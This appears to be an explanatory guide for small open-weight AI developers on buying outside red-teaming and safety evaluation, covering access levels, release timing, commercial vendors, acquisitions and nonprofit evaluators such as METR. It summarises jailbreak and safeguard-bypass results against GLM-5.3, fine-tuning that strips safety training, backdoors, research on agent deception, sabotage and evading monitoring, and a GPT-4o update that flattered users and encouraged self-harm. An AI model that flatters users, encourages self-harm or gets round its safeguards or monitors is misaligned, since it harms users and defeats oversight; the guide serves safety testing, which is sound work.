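# Outside red-teaming and safety evaluation services for small AI developers

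## What is outside red-teaming, and why does an open model need it before release?

Outside red-teaming is a form of safety testing in which people who do not work for an AI developer attack its model to find ways to make it behave harmfully or break its rules. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Security companies, specialist consultancies, nonprofit research groups and government institutes all do this work, usually alongside other kinds of testing, and are collectively called third-party testers. Frontier laboratories, whose models are among the most capable overall (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example), have their own testing teams and also bring in third parties. A small developer, which may be a company, an academic group or a loose online community, has no sizeable testing team.

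Many small developers publish open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone can download these weights, run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material. Developers publish weights largely to allow this, but they cannot control how people use or change the downloaded copies.

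### Evaluation, benchmark, red-teaming, audit

The field has no settled vocabulary. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year where several speakers asked for shared terms. The founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd pointed out there that software people tend to speak of "security" where AI researchers speak of "safety". A buyer needs to distinguish four terms. This section illustrates most of them with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. Z.ai is not a small developer, but outsiders have tested GLM-5.3 in several ways and published their findings.

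An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a capability evaluation measures only what it can do. For instance, the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

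A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that testers score by the same rule for every model. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and its predecessor 77.2. These are Z.ai's own figures from the model's documentation, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards, which include refusal training, filters, account monitoring and other measures against misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

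An audit covers more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For example, someone who checked a developer's data-filtering records to confirm that its model never trained on virology papers would be auditing. An audit produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that others can assess.

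These services provide different kinds of evidence, so one cannot replace another. Benchmark scores allow comparison between models, but a benchmark cannot follow up a suspicious answer, and it no longer separates models once many of them score near the maximum. Red teams can adapt to the model they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as their main advantage over benchmarks. Adapting also makes two red-team reports hard to compare, because the results depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. The safety report also warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low, particularly if it had little access or money.

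### The weights, the system and the application

A tester can examine the bare model, the system, or an application built on the model. The bare model is the weights, including the effects of any safety training. The system is the model together with the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. An application might be a bank's customer-service chatbot with access to the bank's documents.

Testing the whole system makes sense for a company that sells access to a hosted model, because customers never use the model without its filters, but it is the wrong approach for an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that such filters are worth publishing alongside the weights but that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off. Safety training is built into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove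 that too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing-based governance group Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, therefore asks developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of the weights, regardless of how the developer intends people to run it.

Most commercial products test applications, as the trade's buying guides suggest. *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its software-security guidance, divides the systems to test into simple ones, such as chatbots and document-search tools, and advanced ones, such as agents that call other software. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, its measures include how often a guardrail fails, how badly data leaks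 and how often an agent makes an unsafe tool call. OWASP's market survey, *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026*, likewise starts from companies that put AI into business-critical workflows.

These risks are real for a firm that runs a chatbot, but a group that only publishes weights has no customer records to leak and no tool permissions to abuse, so much of that checklist does not apply to it. The larger danger is that the developer will test one system and apply the result to another. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a tester who sees only the chatbot may be unable to tell which. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part.

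### How deep the tester can look

Testers use colours to describe their level of access to a model. The scheme below follows *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What the tester can do | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent) and obvious failures |
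| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and fine-tune it on chosen data | Estimating tendencies more precisely, and bringing out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves hidden |
| White-box | Read and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune it with any training objective | Attacking the internals directly, which can expose behaviour that no prompt happened to trigger |

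Black-box testing is weak mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to sample. Its results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort and skill a tester puts into bringing out the most a model can do. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a bad behaviour).

The labels are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) puts fine-tuning under white-box. A developer offered "white-box" testing should therefore ask what the tester will do with the weights.

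Black-box access is a reasonable starting point for auditing a hosted service, but not a model with downloadable weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets it as the minimum for an audit, partly because answers from the running system are bound to reflect how the system behaves in practice. But people run downloaded models in different ways, so answers from one setup may not reflect how the model behaves in another. One user may run the model as released, another without filters, and a third after a week of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues conclude that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states.

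Charnock and colleagues explain why closed laboratories hold back such access. A tester who sees output probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's architecture, notes on how to defeat the safeguards could leak, and the developer's staff must build and supervise the secure arrangements. Most of these concerns don't apply to a developer that will publish its weights next month anyway. Giving a tester the files early has almost no downside, since the tester could download them after release.

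A confidentiality agreement still makes sense when a tester gets the weights before release, because a leak would take away the developer's choice about whether to release them, and a list of working attacks remains sensitive whoever holds the weights. Somebody must also supply the hardware to run the model. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware hurdle brutal, though most small developers' models will need far less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Open-weight releases usually leave out the data and the training code, so a developer has to hand these over separately if it wants the tester to know where to look.

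Access also includes enough time to test. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun tests that failed. A small developer that sets its own release date can give testers more time than a laboratory racing its competitors, if it can pay for the extra weeks.

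### Why the test has to come first

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which has over three million downloads a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues. A developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. It can also publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who install it. Other developers will meanwhile have built products on the flawed version, and Tse and colleagues warn that an uncorrected flaw in a popular base model can cause failures in many of those products at once.

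Publishing the weights is the best way to find a model's flaws. Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of openness that academics, regulators and civil society can all examine the model with the same tools an attacker would use. But publishing doesn't help fix the flaws, because they are already in circulation by the time the public finds them.

Z.ai's releases show how test results tend to arrive after a model's weights are public. The company published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, until 28 August, to finish safety evaluations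 and security hardening. Tse and colleagues, three of whom are at Z.ai, add that vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings before the weights were released. Fasano and colleagues published their attack results on 29 September. If those results are right, every copy downloaded in the month after release has the weakness they describe.

A pause before release is necessary, but it helps only if the testers look for the right things and the developer acts on what they find. A two-week pause is ten working days, half of what the European code suggests.

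The last fortnight before release may also be too late for the best remedy, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues judge this to be among the most durable protections known for open weights, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may discover poor filtering only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from scratch. Small developers can rarely afford that, so they would do better to let a tester examine partly trained versions during training, and to keep intermediate release options open, such as offering the model through a hosted service first or limiting downloads to approved users.

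Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing and third-party audits for releases that exceed the best closed models. For models well below the frontier, they accept simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community, reasoning that a model adds little risk if it repeats what people can already get easily and cheaply. Most small developers' models belong in this lighter category. The exceptions are likely to be specialised models, for instance in biology or hacking, which can be weak in general but strong in their own field.

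### Why look outside, and what to judge in an offer

The most obvious reason for a small developer to use outside testers is expertise, since a group of five engineers is unlikely to include someone who knows what a dangerous answer about pathogens looks like. Outsiders are also less subject to the pressures within the team. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which close teams suppress their own doubts, and note that a developer under pressure to ship is badly placed to decide whether its model is safe enough. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Business customers, public buyers and regulators have more reason to believe a result that the developer did not produce, and a record of independent testing may help to show reasonable care if something later goes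 wrong.

Brundage and colleagues have some evidence that outside testing leads to repairs. British and American government testers found problems before release, and the developers then fixed them. But those developers were frontier laboratories with staff to make the repairs, and the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* concern closed models, so only part of the argument applies to a small group releasing open weights.

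A developer should check four things in an offer, starting with scope, meaning what the tester will examine and which harms it will look for. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compare choosing the scope to a bank hiring a red team. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they will make staff suspicious if the aim is to see whether an employee will fall for a con. A team with the wrong tools may miss the bank's real weaknesses and leave it with a false sense of security.

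The depth of a red-team test depends on the testers' access, time and skill. According to OWASP's guide, good testers demonstrate reproducible attacks that run over several turns of conversation, report findings specific to the model, and have a human check the serious ones. Bad signs include presenting a stock library of known jailbreaks as original work and promising complete coverage.

Deeper testing costs more because the tester checks more things instead of taking them on trust. The developer should ask whether the quoted price includes a second round of testing after it has changed the model, because it won't know whether a fix works until someone retests it.

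Independence is the hardest of the four to judge from a proposal. Under the common auditee-pays model, the developer chooses and pays its own tester, which gives the tester a reason to keep the client happy. Before signing, the developer can at least ask who owns and funds the tester, and agree in writing with the tester on who decides what to publish if the results are bad.

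## Which companies sell AI red-teaming, and what do they sell?

Companies sell very different things as AI red-teaming. Some rent out software that sends prewritten attacks to a chatbot, some supply engineers for a few weeks, and some offer prizes to outsiders for finding flaws. The table sorts the main types by what the buyer receives. The last column is the most relevant to a developer that publishes only weights.

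| Type of provider | Examples | What the buyer receives | Can it test a bare open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning platform | Mindgard, SPLX, Enkrypt AI, HiddenLayer, Promptfoo | Access to software, and a ranked list of the attacks that worked | Yes, if the developer runs the model on a server, but most products target applications |
| Security consultancy | Trail of Bits, NCC Group | Experts' time, a written report and code that reproduces each finding | Yes, for some services |
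| Crowd or bounty platform | HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Gray Swan's Arena | Working attacks from many outsiders | Yes, if someone hosts the model and judges the entries |
| Abuse specialist | Alice | Tests drawn from records of real fraud, extremism and other abuse | Yes, through a separate service for AI laboratories |
| Specialist in dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Irregular, Haize Labs | Measurements of what a model can do in an attacker's hands, or of how easily its safeguards fail | Yes, models are the main subject |
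| Private-benchmark firm | Vals AI | Scores on secret test items, with comparisons to other models | Yes, though the scores mostly measure usefulness |

### Automated scanning platforms

A customer connects a scanning platform to an AI system. The platform sends prompts from a library of known attacks, and a scoring program checks whether each reply broke a rule. The scan needs no human tester, so the customer can repeat it whenever the system changes. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists six commercial platforms (Mindgard, SPLX, Adversa AI, Gray Swan, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode) and ten open-source tools.

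Dreadnode, a fairly typical vendor, has a platform that runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. These include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. The platform also looks for weak points in the servers that an agent uses to reach its tools, according to Deutscher (2026) in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. Agent Security Index lists the same product as having over 70 attack strategies, over 600 ways of transforming them and over 130 scorers. Vendors have no agreed way to count attacks, so a buyer learns little from comparing the sizes of two attack libraries.

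The customer gets a list of problems ranked by severity. Dreadnode also matches each problem to an entry in a recognised scheme, such as OWASP's top ten risks for language-model software or the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The matching is useful to a bank whose auditors already work from those schemes, but little help to a research group deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

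Many vendors sell the scan together with products that protect a running system. SPLX offers an inventory of a company's AI systems, automated red-teaming, repairs and live filters (Kovacs, *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*). Enkrypt AI turns rules such as the EU AI Act into controls that its software enforces automatically (Maundrill, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*).

HiddenLayer, based in Austin, Texas, also inspects model files. According to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026), the company's product checks models and the software packages they depend on for tampering before deployment, and red-team exercises then probe the same models for weaknesses. The tampering check is mainly useful to companies that run models made by others, so a small developer is more likely to have made the model being checked than to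 be the customer.

The industry encourages buyers to test whole AI systems rather than models alone. SourceForge, a software directory, describes Mindgard as evaluating full AI systems in context "rather than testing models in isolation". Agent Security Index tells buyers to check that a tool can attack their real application, "not just a bare model". This advice doesn't suit developers releasing open-weight models, who need to test the model itself.

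Still, small developers face no technical barrier to using these scanners. A scanner sends prompts and reads the replies, so a developer can run its model on a rented server and connect the scanner to it. The scan covers only what prompts can bring out and does not test the effects of fine-tuning. Some of the tools best suited to a bare model are also free, such as Nvidia's open-source garak, which scans a model directly for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks.

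Promptfoo offers free, open-source software for evaluating and red-teaming language-model applications, and sells an enterprise version to large companies. OpenAI (2026) says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo.

### Consultancies and crowds

Security consultancies sell experts' time. Trail of Bits offers reviews of everything from training data and hardware to finished agents, as described in *AI/ML Security and Safety*. Its review teams combine machine-learning researchers with cryptographers and software-security engineers. NCC Group, a British consultancy, is in the same business.

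The report from such a firm is more useful to an engineer than a scanner's list. For each finding, Trail of Bits promises a severity rating, an estimate of how hard the flaw is to exploit, an attack scenario, and a runnable demonstration. The firm presents its findings in person and retests the repairs, and the client can keep using the test programs.

Trail of Bits accepts models without an application around them. Its capability evaluations measure how well a model attacks or defends software, compared with human experts, the best existing tools, and novices who use AI. The comparison with novices is especially relevant to open-weight models, because one of the main worries about them is that they will let unskilled people do what only experts could do before. But the firm presents the service mainly as a way for customers to choose AI tools for their own security work, so a developer would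 have to ask for a different emphasis.

Trail of Bits lists only two published AI engagements, both from 2023. It spent four weeks on YOLOv7, an image-recognition model, and two weeks on Safetensors, a file format for storing model weights. Both were reviews of openly available AI software, and neither involved trying to get a language model to give dangerous answers. Clients often keep such reports private, so the list probably understates the firm's experience.

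Crowd platforms use a large, changing group of outsiders instead of a small expert team. HackerOne and Bugcrowd come from software security, where they connect companies with freelance hackers who earn a bounty for each flaw they prove. In the AI version, the customer specifies what counts as a successful attack, outsiders attempt it, and the customer pays for the attempts that succeed. Gray Swan, which grew out of academic research on attacking models, runs contests of this kind in its public Arena.

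The buyer of a bounty programme receives many individual attacks, and someone has to check each one, discard duplicates and work out what the rest have in common. A five-person developer may not have the security staff that a large company has for this, and would then have to pay the platform to do it. The developer also has to keep the model behind a hosted interface during the contest, because giving the weights to several hundred strangers would amount to releasing them, and the contest would then come too late to inform the decision about whether to release.

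Gray Swan also sells Shade, an automated red-teaming agent that tests models and agents before deployment. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that the company has just over 20 customers among frontier laboratories and large enterprises.

### Specialists in abuse and dangerous capabilities

Alice, an Israeli company, specializes in online abuse more than software flaws. It was founded in 2018 and called ActiveFence until 2026, and its analysts spent most of that time tracking fraud rings, extremist networks and coordinated manipulation on consumer platforms. According to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026), everything they logged went into a database called Rabbit Hole, which now supplies material for attacks on AI models. The analysts have spent years collecting the coded language that extremist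 recruiters use, which a generalist security tester may not know.

Alice sells one service to enterprises and another to organisations that build models. The enterprise product, WonderBuild, attacks customer-facing applications and agents before launch. Alice's *WonderBuild* describes thousands of tests based on the customer's own policies, with results that security and legal teams can use to approve the launch. Alice's *AI Security Reference* lists red-teaming, safety benchmarking and "model hardening" for foundation-model laboratories, which train large general-purpose models. A developer with only model weights needs this second service but could easily buy WonderBuild by mistake, because Alice promotes its product suite to teams launching customer-facing AI in regulated industries.

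Anthropic, Google and Cohere are among the laboratories that use Alice. Alice's researchers try to break the laboratories' models before release, according to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026). They simulate malicious prompts and agent tasks, and look for jailbreaks, prompt injection and unintended behaviour. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive, declined to say which models they had tested, citing confidentiality. This is normal for commercial work, but it means a small developer cannot look up one of Alice's reports for these laboratories to see what it would be getting.

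Irregular tests for dangerous capabilities, especially in hacking. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and raised $80 million in September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) describes its work as running next-generation models through adversarial environments in partnership with leading AI developers. Its usual customer is therefore a frontier laboratory, but the method also works on open-weight models, as Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 showed. The test counts the simulated attacks that a model completes, and a developer can compare this count with those for models already available. The comparison is much more useful for deciding whether to release a model than a list of successful jailbreaks.

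Haize Labs, a startup, builds software that automatically searches for inputs that defeat AI safeguards. For an open model, this tests how well the refusal training holds up against prompting, but not against fine-tuning.

### Private benchmarks

Vals AI sells measurement of AI models. Its staff write test items with specialists in law, finance, medicine and software, and score many models on them. They keep the items secret because models can pick up published ones during training, and a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers.

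Vals AI divides most of its benchmarks into three sets of items. Anyone can read the public set, which shows what kind of task to expect. Companies can license a larger private set for their own testing. Vals AI keeps the third set in-house and publishes rankings based only on results from that set. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that when items are secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

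A customer learns how accurate and fast the model is, how much it costs to run, and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Each score has an error bar. For a benchmark that Vals AI runs once, this is the standard error, s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of their scores. A model that answers 60% of 200 right-or-wrong items correctly has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a rival would be weak evidence that it is better. The error bar does not include variation from rewording the prompts or changing how the model is deployed.

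These benchmarks measure capability and reliability on professional tasks. A high score is almost no evidence of safety, since a model that drafts excellent contracts could also explain how to poison a reservoir. Vals AI's closest work to safety testing is a set of frontier-risk benchmarks, which *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) announced in August 2026. They cover cyberattack skills and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones), with early work on mental health. Vals AI compares models directly, so a developer doesn't need a finished application. However, it measures running costs using hosting companies' prices, so a developer whose model isn't hosted would probably have to arrange hosting first.

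### The takeovers

Between 2024 and 2026, large security companies bought many of the specialist testers. The prices of the first four deals in the table come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and the Dreadnode price is a *Wall Street Journal* figure that Otto repeats.

| Company bought | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
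| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Not announced |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not announced |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | Not announced |
| Virtue AI | Fortinet | August 2026 | Not announced |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | $95 million (reported) |

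Anaconda announced on 4 August 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt AI, and Maundrill confirms the deal. CrowdStrike has signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed when Agent Security Index updated its list on 9 November. CrowdStrike expects to complete it in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year.

Forrester counted eight large vendors that had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on startups that secure companies' AI. Kovacs found only nine purchases of AI-security specialists among more than 360 cybersecurity deals in 2025 up to early November. Even so, the acquisitions have affected half of the six commercial red-teaming platforms on Agent Security Index's list. SPLX and Enkrypt AI have new owners, and Dreadnode is about to get one.

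According to Forrester, the buyers wanted skilled staff, a quicker route to market and products that Fortune 500 companies had already started to use, and above all they did not want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI. Several wanted live protection more than testing. Check Point bought Lakera for filters that guard running models and agents, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for much the same purpose. CrowdStrike's November purchases suggest the same preference. It is reportedly paying $400 million for Fiddler AI, which mainly monitors agents as they run, and less than $100 million for Dreadnode, which tests systems by attacking them before deployment.

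The takeovers are convenient for these vendors' existing customers, who will get AI testing as part of a security suite they already pay for, but a small developer has no such suite. CrowdStrike will build Dreadnode's technology into Falcon Guardian, which maps the AI agents inside a company, and a group that publishes weights has no fleet of agents to map. Forrester advises customers to ask whether vendors will bundle AI security or sell it separately. If it is only sold in a bundle, a small developer may not be able to buy it.

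Two of the deals are less discouraging. OpenAI says it will keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tool while it builds the enterprise features into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Small developers can therefore keep using the free version, although a frontier lab now owns it, which matters for independence. Anaconda distributes open-source software packages, so it probably has more small AI developers among its users than any of the other buyers. But it says it plans to use Enkrypt AI to govern the path from a builder's first prompt to an application running in production.

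### Whom the market serves

Three funding rounds in the summer of 2026 show where investors expect the customers to be. Alice raised $140 million on 25 August in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital. Dina reports that Schwartz told Bloomberg the company was worth close to $1 billion, but Israeli newspapers put its value at $700 million to $800 million. Alice's income comes mostly from the top of the market. Alice (2026) claims eight of the ten leading AI laboratories as customers and nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

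HiddenLayer raised $100 million a week later and will spend it mainly on guarding AI agents and coding assistants while they run. HiddenLayer (2026) lists new customers in banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals, airlines, and the US defence and intelligence communities. It also works for one unnamed frontier model provider.

Vals AI, which raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation on 13 August, has a more mixed set of customers. Krishnan, who announced the round for the company, said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in their model documentation. Enterprises use its benchmarks to choose a model to build on, and the company has supported the US Department of Commerce.

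The scanning platforms largely serve enterprises that deploy AI rather than people who release models. Gartner Peer Insights, a site where buyers review business software, describes the typical users of AI security testing as the security, engineering and compliance teams responsible for safeguarding AI applications. HiddenLayer's customer list and Promptfoo's use within Fortune 500 companies fit that description.

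The claim fails for Alice's laboratory service, for Irregular, and for much of what Gray Swan and Vals AI do, because their customers include the world's best-known model developers. Releasing weights doesn't rule a developer out either. Alice has announced a partnership with the AI companies Inflection AI and AI21 on the safety of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. But Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, and the customers these firms advertise are large enterprises, governments and well-funded laboratories, not university groups or volunteer communities.

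This evidence is limited because companies advertise their most impressive customers. A firm that tested a model for a ten-person startup would have little reason to put it in a press release. The advertising shows which customers the vendors want, but not whether they would turn a small developer away. Most of the scanning platforms don't publish prices, so the developer has to ask for a quote to find out.

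The developer should tell sellers at the start that it will publish the weights and has no application to test. Otherwise a salesperson will probably offer the standard product for applications. The developer should ask for a test of the model itself, without filters, and a comparison with open models that people can already download. Trail of Bits, Alice and Irregular all describe work of roughly this kind. With a scanning platform, the developer would have to host the model, choose the relevant attacks and interpret the results itself, so a free tool may work just as well.

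## Which nonprofit evaluators test models, and would they take a small developer's?

Nonprofit evaluators probably won't test a typical small developer's model on request. There are only a handful, and they mostly choose to test models from the largest AI companies. A small developer has a better chance if its model could be dangerous in a particular field, or if it can offer testers access that the large companies withhold. Nonprofits have tested several open-weight models, but usually after release and without the developer's help.

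### What each group tests

Most of these groups specialise. Brundage and colleagues say that Apollo Research concentrates on deception, Transluce on white-box evaluation and SecureBio on biological risk, and that FAR.AI tests how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. It now also studies whether agents might act against people's intentions, and whether anyone could detect and contain them if they did. The last column of the table is a guess based on each group's specialism, since none is known to publish such a list.

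| Group | Main subject | Small developer's model most likely to interest it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI agents can do without human help | A coding model or agent close to the frontier |
| SecureBio | Help with causing biological harm | A model with specialist training in biology |
| Transluce | Model internals and behaviour | A model that comes with its training data and partly trained versions |
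| FAR.AI | Safeguards under attack | A model with a new kind of built-in protection |
| Apollo Research | Deception | A capable agent, or a model whose training may have encouraged deception |
| Humane Intelligence | Public red-teaming, in which many people from outside the developer attack a model | A model for the general public, especially in a language that large companies neglect |

Public red-teaming suits harms that ordinary people can recognise, such as insults, stereotypes and bad advice. A crowd can't judge whether an answer about a virus is accurate enough to be dangerous, so a biology model needs specialists.

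Brundage and colleagues counted Apollo Research among the nonprofits in January 2026. Its legal form could have changed since then, so a developer that wants a nonprofit tester for independence should ask Apollo whether it is still one.

Several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, the first of which is AEF-1. The founding members are METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research institute RAND, AVERI (where Brundage works), Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Humane Intelligence were not among the founders. The forum's purpose is to coordinate evaluators, so it is unlikely to assign a tester to a developer.

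### How METR works

METR doesn't charge for evaluations. Its money comes mainly from donors, including foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept free model access and large numbers of free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) from AI companies.

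Under these rules, a small developer would pay no fee for a METR evaluation, but it can't buy a place in the queue either. METR's staff are also expensive. Beth Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier laboratories to hire them.

METR raised around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It plans to spend the money on studying autonomous capabilities and recursive self-improvement, evaluating the systems that monitor AI agents, assessing risks and investigating incidents. This work mostly concerns the most advanced AI, so the new money may not help METR take on many small developers.

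METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. Barnes (2024), in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described this work as research collaborations or "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", and said that nobody should consider the models audited, although some people had taken METR for an official auditor. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. The labs had made no formal commitment to use the results when deciding whether to release the models. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

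METR has since moved closer to auditing. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage work, including the report's methods, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, although three of them work at METR. METR also read the unredacted version of a different document, so it could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Reviews like these require a detailed risk report, which few small developers have.

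A small developer that gets a METR evaluation should describe it as a measurement of certain capabilities. Calling it an audit or a certificate would claim more than METR claimed for its own early work.

### How evaluators choose models

Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators can't test everything, so they prioritize based on a system's expected risk and how much they would learn from testing it, for instance by trying a new kind of access or analysis.

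Both criteria count against most small developers. For example, if a group fine-tunes a popular open model to make a better writing assistant, its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available. Testers would also learn little from it, because they have probably seen the original model or one much like it.

Staff are scarce as well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on testing frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 of them, counting only technical staff. The nonprofits are much smaller. In January 2026, they put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

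METR's website now lists about two dozen technical staff. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes four people 20 working days each, or 80 person-days. Working 220 days a year, 24 people could do about 66 evaluations if they did nothing else. But they also have to invent the tests, write up results and do other research. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 12 reports between August 2024 and November 2025, or about nine a year. METR could fit in a small developer's model, but it would probably have to postpone something it considers more important.

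METR's choices so far suggest that it rarely makes this trade. Its full list of 13 reports, starting with one on GPT-4 and Claude, covers models from only four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and looked for weaknesses in both companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's 2026 announcements up to early November include no evaluation of a small developer's model.

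This is a sensible way to use scarce experts if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. But models that could do moderate harm, such as a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm, may never rank high enough for a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks to test them. Their developers will more often have to use commercial testers or free tools.

### The open-weight models they have tested

Nonprofits can test an open-weight model without permission by downloading it or using a copy that someone else hosts. METR's tests are the best documented, and the table shows when METR ran them.

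| Model | What METR did | When | Did the developer take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tested autonomous capabilities | Published 48 days after release | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tested autonomous capabilities and AI research skills | Published 44 days after release | No |
| Six DeepSeek and Qwen models, including the two above | Measured how long a task each could complete | Published between one month and just over a year after release | No |
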